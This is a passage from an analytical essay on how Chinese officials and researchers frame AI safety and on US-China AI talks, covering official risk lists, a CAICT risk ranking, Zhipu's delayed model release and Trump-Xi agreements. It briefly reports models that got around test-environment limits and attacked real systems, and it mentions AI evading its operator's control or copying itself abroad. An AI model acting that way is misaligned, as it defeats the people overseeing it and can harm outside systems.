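- **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
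- **Cyberattacks.** New American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos make it far cheaper to find and exploit software flaws, and so endanger critical infrastructure.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless users enter sensitive material into foreign products.
- **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
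- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms may amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
- **Warfare.** AI is moving from a supporting part on the battlefield to a key one, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in The Straits Times that Chen does not mention human extinction. The six headings also omit loss of control. None of Chen's reported remedies would slow AI down. They include a platform to monitor AI risks, faster legislation and more research on domestic chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

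The list still includes one danger that Western researchers would call catastrophic, a large cyberattack on infrastructure. Chen's job is to catch spies and protect the Party's rule, so the order of the list is weak evidence of how the rest of the government ranks these dangers. An intelligence chief elsewhere might also begin with foreign influence operations.

Twelve days earlier, an official of the CAC itself had given a different list. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI currently faces five main kinds of safety/security risk") reports a press conference by Wang Lihong, a deputy director in the CAC's cybersecurity bureau. The first risk is the technical fragility of AI. The second is that leaps in capability are revealing an "extreme" risk of loss of control, and Wang cited recent cases in which models got around the limits of a test environment and attacked real systems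 outside it. Illegal and harmful content comes fourth, grouped with the danger that AI makes sensitive biological research easier.

This is the best single reply to Colville, because it comes from the agency behind the standard he cites. An official at that agency, which also censors chatbots, listed loss of control separately from harmful content, and ahead of it. The CAC also already makes developers test their models and report to it before launch, so it could add questions about weapons or deception to those tests without building a new system.

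Other official texts are more open to Lee's interpretation. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and Lee asks whose control Xi meant. In a commentary on the speech, the state news agency Xinhua quotes his call for timely measures against loss of control. But the dangers it describes are milder than that phrase suggests: biased algorithms, people seeing only opinions they already hold, and misuse of data.

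### Unlikely for now

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a report on AI safety in November 2025. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT suggested ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots a medium priority because they are common but not very harmful. It gave a medium-to-low priority to loss of control over AGI, which it considered extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

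CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This difference and the low ranking both appear to support Colville, but CAICT's reason for the ranking has little to do with the meaning of *anquan*. Its researchers describe roughly the same danger as their Western counterparts and expect it later. New evidence can change that forecast, which CAICT made before the 2026 incidents that Wang Lihong cited.

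The report also covers censorship and catastrophic misuse together. CAICT tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. It rated two of the models high-risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) highlights another result from the report. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories", and called this a new kind of "content security" risk.

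### How remote the danger seems

The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that doomsday warnings about AI feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. If so, officials will feel little public pressure to prevent an AI catastrophe. The reporter, Lily Kuo, imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. People who trust the state to do that have less reason to fear losing control, though the response depends on officials noticing in time and on the system being unable to copy itself abroad.

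Public silence is hard to interpret in a country that censors debate. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes this silence to "control, not consent". Surveys are little help, since Concordia already considered the available ones outdated in 2023.

Western warnings do reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined how Chinese online media covered four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years, including one by Amodei. The summaries were often urgent and treated the arguments as credible, but tended not to mention the rivalry with the United States or the Party's control. Readers of these summaries are probably more interested in AI than most people, so this finding and Kuo's report can both be right.

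### How far the two cases conflict

Colville and Sheehan agree more than their exchange suggests. Both accept that the CAC's chatbot rules are largely about political content, and Sheehan's case never depended on those rules. Colville's warning is most useful for documents, such as the company pledge, that mention "AI safety" without naming a danger. Readers should look at who issued such a document and what else it covers before assuming that it concerns catastrophe.

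The stronger claim, that Chinese officials mean only political control when they speak of AI safety, was already doubtful in July 2025, because the first AI Safety Governance Framework had described an AI that seizes control from humans. Wang Lihong's list and the *Qiushi* article have since made it untenable. The two sides still disagree about how much the newer meaning matters compared with the older one. Lee's account of the ministries and CAICT's ranking both suggest that the newer meaning mattered much less in late 2025 and 2026.

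One disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Colville cites the view that helping authoritarian governments manipulate information is one of the catastrophic risks of AI. On that view, passing the CAC's political tests makes a Chinese chatbot more dangerous. Chinese and American officials could agree on how to test whether a model helps people make anthrax and still disagree about whether that chatbot is safe.

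## Whether Chinese concern changes what Beijing will do

Chinese leaders could fully agree with the *Qiushi* article and still refuse any deal that slowed Chinese AI. Chris McGuire makes perhaps the strongest case that they would refuse in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, shortly before President Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire led US policy on AI and China on President Biden's National Security Council. He accepts that terrorists who used AI to build a biological weapon would threaten both countries, and that the two will eventually have to cooperate, but he doubts that talks alone will get Beijing to do so.

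### Why McGuire expects little from talks

McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI, and thinks Beijing is more afraid of falling further behind than of anything a terrorist might do with a model. As evidence he cites the smuggling of American chips and "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A government with these priorities, he argues, will not sign an agreement that stops it from catching up.

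Sheehan has said much the same about what worries Chinese leaders most, so he can't simply dismiss this. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would reduce the risks from its own systems, whatever the other does, because its own security requires it. A Chinese model that helps criminals attack water plants endangers Chinese water plants too. This reasoning works for tests and safeguards that take developers little time, but not for a slowdown, because a country that slows down alone falls behind.

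Even the shared fear of terrorists may be weaker than McGuire assumes. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast transcript from May 2026, Sheehan suggested that Beijing worries less than Washington about foreign terrorists armed with AI. He called his own idea half-baked, and the other two speakers told him it was a bad take.

McGuire's main evidence is the first official US-China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. By his account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same mismatch. McGuire writes that Beijing had "long sought" such a dialogue, and concludes that it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology.

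Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on the same National Security Council, remembers the lead-up to Geneva differently. He told ChinaTalk that the Americans pushed for the talks and that Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder", partly because it resented the export controls. Chinese officials agreed to talk when they saw that the world expected leadership from the two countries and that they had little to lose by talking. The two accounts may describe different years, but if Gewirtz is right, Beijing did not seek the meeting in order to get chips. That is only mildly encouraging, since a government that joins talks because it has little to lose may leave if that changes.

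The talks then lapsed for two years, and Gewirtz blames Washington for at least part of that gap. Vice President Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety until they saw how well Anthropic's Mythos model could hack.

Beijing's behaviour over chips has also become harder to reconcile with McGuire's reading. Gewirtz noted in May 2026 that Chinese regulators were stopping companies from buying Nvidia chips. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing may still want the better chips it can't buy.

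### Arms control without trust

Later in 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*), but the Carnegie Endowment thinks the talks made no meaningful progress. McGuire calls the agreement sensible but probably "a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

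The agreement shows that Beijing will accept at least one limit on AI. But this limit was easy to accept, because no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine and the promise doesn't slow the development of Chinese models.

McGuire expects Beijing to resist harder limits because of its old distrust of arms control. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions hastened the Soviet decline. McGuire adds that Washington and Moscow achieved nothing in nuclear negotiations until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them. Nine months later they signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban, but Chinese leaders have never had such a scare.

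Chinese experts who wrote about the May 2026 summit partly support McGuire. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that the United States alone had defined. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. But both wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and tell each other about incidents. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, suggested extending the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia. None of them speaks for the government. Their proposals resemble the 1963 hotline more than a treaty limiting weapons, so distrust of arms control need not rule them out.

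McGuire also objects that nobody could verify an agreement and that China would probably break it. Sheehan himself thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and his proposal doesn't include any. Officials and scientists would mainly compare ways to test whether a model can, for example, design new pathogens or evade its operator's control. Learning to test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build it, so Sheehan would share only methods that add far more safety than capability. He thinks Americans would want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

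Sheehan also thinks American officials could learn from the talks themselves. They could not take a Chinese assurance on trust, but he says such talks often make clear whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. Former US officials made a related argument in July, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They said talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Sheehan concedes that understanding a danger is different from acting on it. A well-briefed delegation could also give a false impression.

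### Pressure first

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's calculation. Washington could relax its chip controls and hope for good faith. It could wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could close the loopholes in the controls, which he thinks would extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He recommends the third, alongside a narrow dialogue on safety. He thinks a China that was far behind and afraid of American AI would accept limits on itself to get even modest limits on the United States. It would then keep its word because Washington could use superior American models to detect cheating.

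That final step is hard to reconcile with the objection about verification. If better models would let Washington detect violations, verification is difficult but not impossible. Pressure could also backfire, since a government whose main fear is falling behind has more reason to race when the gap grows. McGuire answers that Beijing will resist only while it thinks it can catch up. His plan therefore depends on China giving up once it is two years behind, and he gives no example of a rival that gave up because it had fallen too far behind.

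McGuire and Sheehan agree that Washington should not trade chips for promises about safety. Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted only that trade, because he thinks a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly.

### Do worried scientists sway the Party?

If Beijing acts for its own reasons, it matters who persuades it that AI is dangerous. Sheehan thinks Chinese academics have a strong voice in policy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest came to a similar view in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They took a speech by Xi as a sign that scientists worried about catastrophe might be influencing him.

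They were less sure that this influence had changed policy. By June 2025 the scientists' international work had not led to substantive safety policies in China, such as rigorous testing of its frontier models. Company founders can reach the leadership too. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, the company's head had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi.

Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people involved in TC260's safety framework said in September 2025 that misuse and loss of control were on the government's agenda, but that it had not yet decided what it thought about them. Early in 2026 a new working group on technical standards for AI safety/security began work under Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the Chinese institutions most concerned about these risks. So scientists have helped put the subject on the agenda and now help write standards. It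 is much less certain that they can win an argument against the ministries responsible for growth, which Lee thinks have far more authority.

Their influence is also hard to separate from that of events. Sheehan himself attributes the change in Chinese thinking largely to the technology. Officials who became alarmed after Mythos might have done so without any professor's warnings.

### What institutions and companies have done

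The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is disappointing by Sheehan's own test, which was to watch for new institutions. The American and British institutes are government bodies that test models, whereas CnAISDA is a network of existing universities and laboratories whose main job is to represent China abroad. In 2025 Elmgren and colleagues found that it had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website, and that its address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua.

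CnAISDA's network structure isn't in itself a sign of indifference, since Canada and France chose a similar one. Some members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, run their own tests for dangerous capabilities in models, and CnAISDA's founding document calls for warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". But many observers had expected the Third Plenum clause to produce a body that would supervise Chinese developers, and CnAISDA was not set up to do that.

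Chinese companies' record on their pledges was no better. Elmgren and colleagues found in 2025 that no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though they called compliance elsewhere "patchy". When Chinese companies renewed their own pledge that July, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, DeepSeek did not sign. In May 2026 Sheehan still considered Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks "nowhere near" the American level. He partly blamed regulation. In his account, Chinese companies put so much effort into compulsory tests that they add few voluntary ones, while American companies have historically had few rules to follow and more time for voluntary testing.

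The clearest sign of change came in August 2026. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's supervision. Zhipu tested the model with selected security partners during the delay, then released the weights as planned. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead permanently restricted their most capable hacking models to registered organisations.

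A Chinese company delayed a product by two weeks because of a dangerous capability, which the earlier record gave little reason to expect. The delay gave defenders a head start, but it provided no lasting control over who uses the model, because nobody can recall weights after their release.

Binding rules have focused on harms other than loss of control. In April 2026 regulators completed a regulation on human-like AI that deals with addiction, harm to minors and psychosis. Sheehan also mentions "emerging safeguards" for AI agents, which could come closer to addressing loss of control. He describes a pattern in how China regulated the internet, in which the Party first secures control over speech, then promotes the technology, and later deals with its wider effects. Gewirtz expects an eventual broader crackdown on AI companies, like the one on the internet giants. If so, Beijing may well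 impose costly safety rules, but it would do so for domestic reasons and on its own schedule.

### The slowdown dispute

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed almost exactly the sequence McGuire recommends, and Chinese officials and state media reacted with hostility. He paired his call for a slowdown with calls for chip controls and action against distillation because he thought America could slow down only to the extent that it led China. Besides the foreign ministry's charge of fearmongering, the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". State media attacked the two-step plan as an attempt to hold China back and then exclude it from writing the rules.

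Sheehan and Zhuang compare this with the summer, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 AI employees all said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media gave those statements some coverage, but no official attack followed. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that Beijing was reacting mainly to how Amodei wrote about China. This is plausible, though official silence in July does not mean officials liked the idea of a slower pace.

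Sheehan and Zhuang also report that some influential members of China's AI policy community have privately expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down, though they say the wider community is "in no way embracing" a slowdown. Outsiders can't check these private conversations. The distinction Sheehan and Zhuang draw between scepticism and rejection still matters in practice, because a sceptic who doubts Amodei's motives might listen to the same proposal from someone else, while a government that rejects any limit on its AI would not.

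### What Trump and Xi agreed

While state media were attacking Amodei, Chinese officials were preparing for talks with the US. On 20 September Bessent proposed to them that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip controls. Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit as a whole.

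The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention this. According to Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

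Whether the new dialogue has met depends on whether the September trade talks count. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held a "first dialogue on AI" during those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), and Xinhua said the "next round" would be in November. But when a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, a foreign ministry spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date or explained who would staff the incident channel or how serious an incident must be to require a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is not clear whether the November round took place.

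The table compares these events with what McGuire and Sheehan had expected.

| Expectation | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire: Beijing wants safety talks for access to technology | Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel after talks that left out chips | Poor |
| McGuire: Beijing will not accept limits on its AI development | The leaders announced none | Good, though Trump also opposed global rules |
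| McGuire: nuclear weapons are probably the only military field where both will limit AI | Bessent reports a wider agreement; Xinhua does not mention it | Poor, if Bessent is right |
| Sheehan, in May: very little chance of a working hotline or other concrete result | The governments agreed on an incident channel but have not explained how it will work | Too early to tell |
| Sheehan, in July: no binding deal, but each country may act at home | No binding deal; Zhipu briefly delayed a model | Good, on thin evidence |

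Both men expected no binding deal, so its absence does not favour either view. McGuire could also credit American pressure for Beijing's cooperation. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and three days later Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI risks. But Beijing had already agreed to a dialogue in May and again in September. The new restrictions did not stop Xi from discussing AI safety, and there is no evidence that they made him more willing to. The hardest test of McGuire's prediction would be a measure that required a Chinese company to hold back a model for a long time, and the two governments have not yet announced one.
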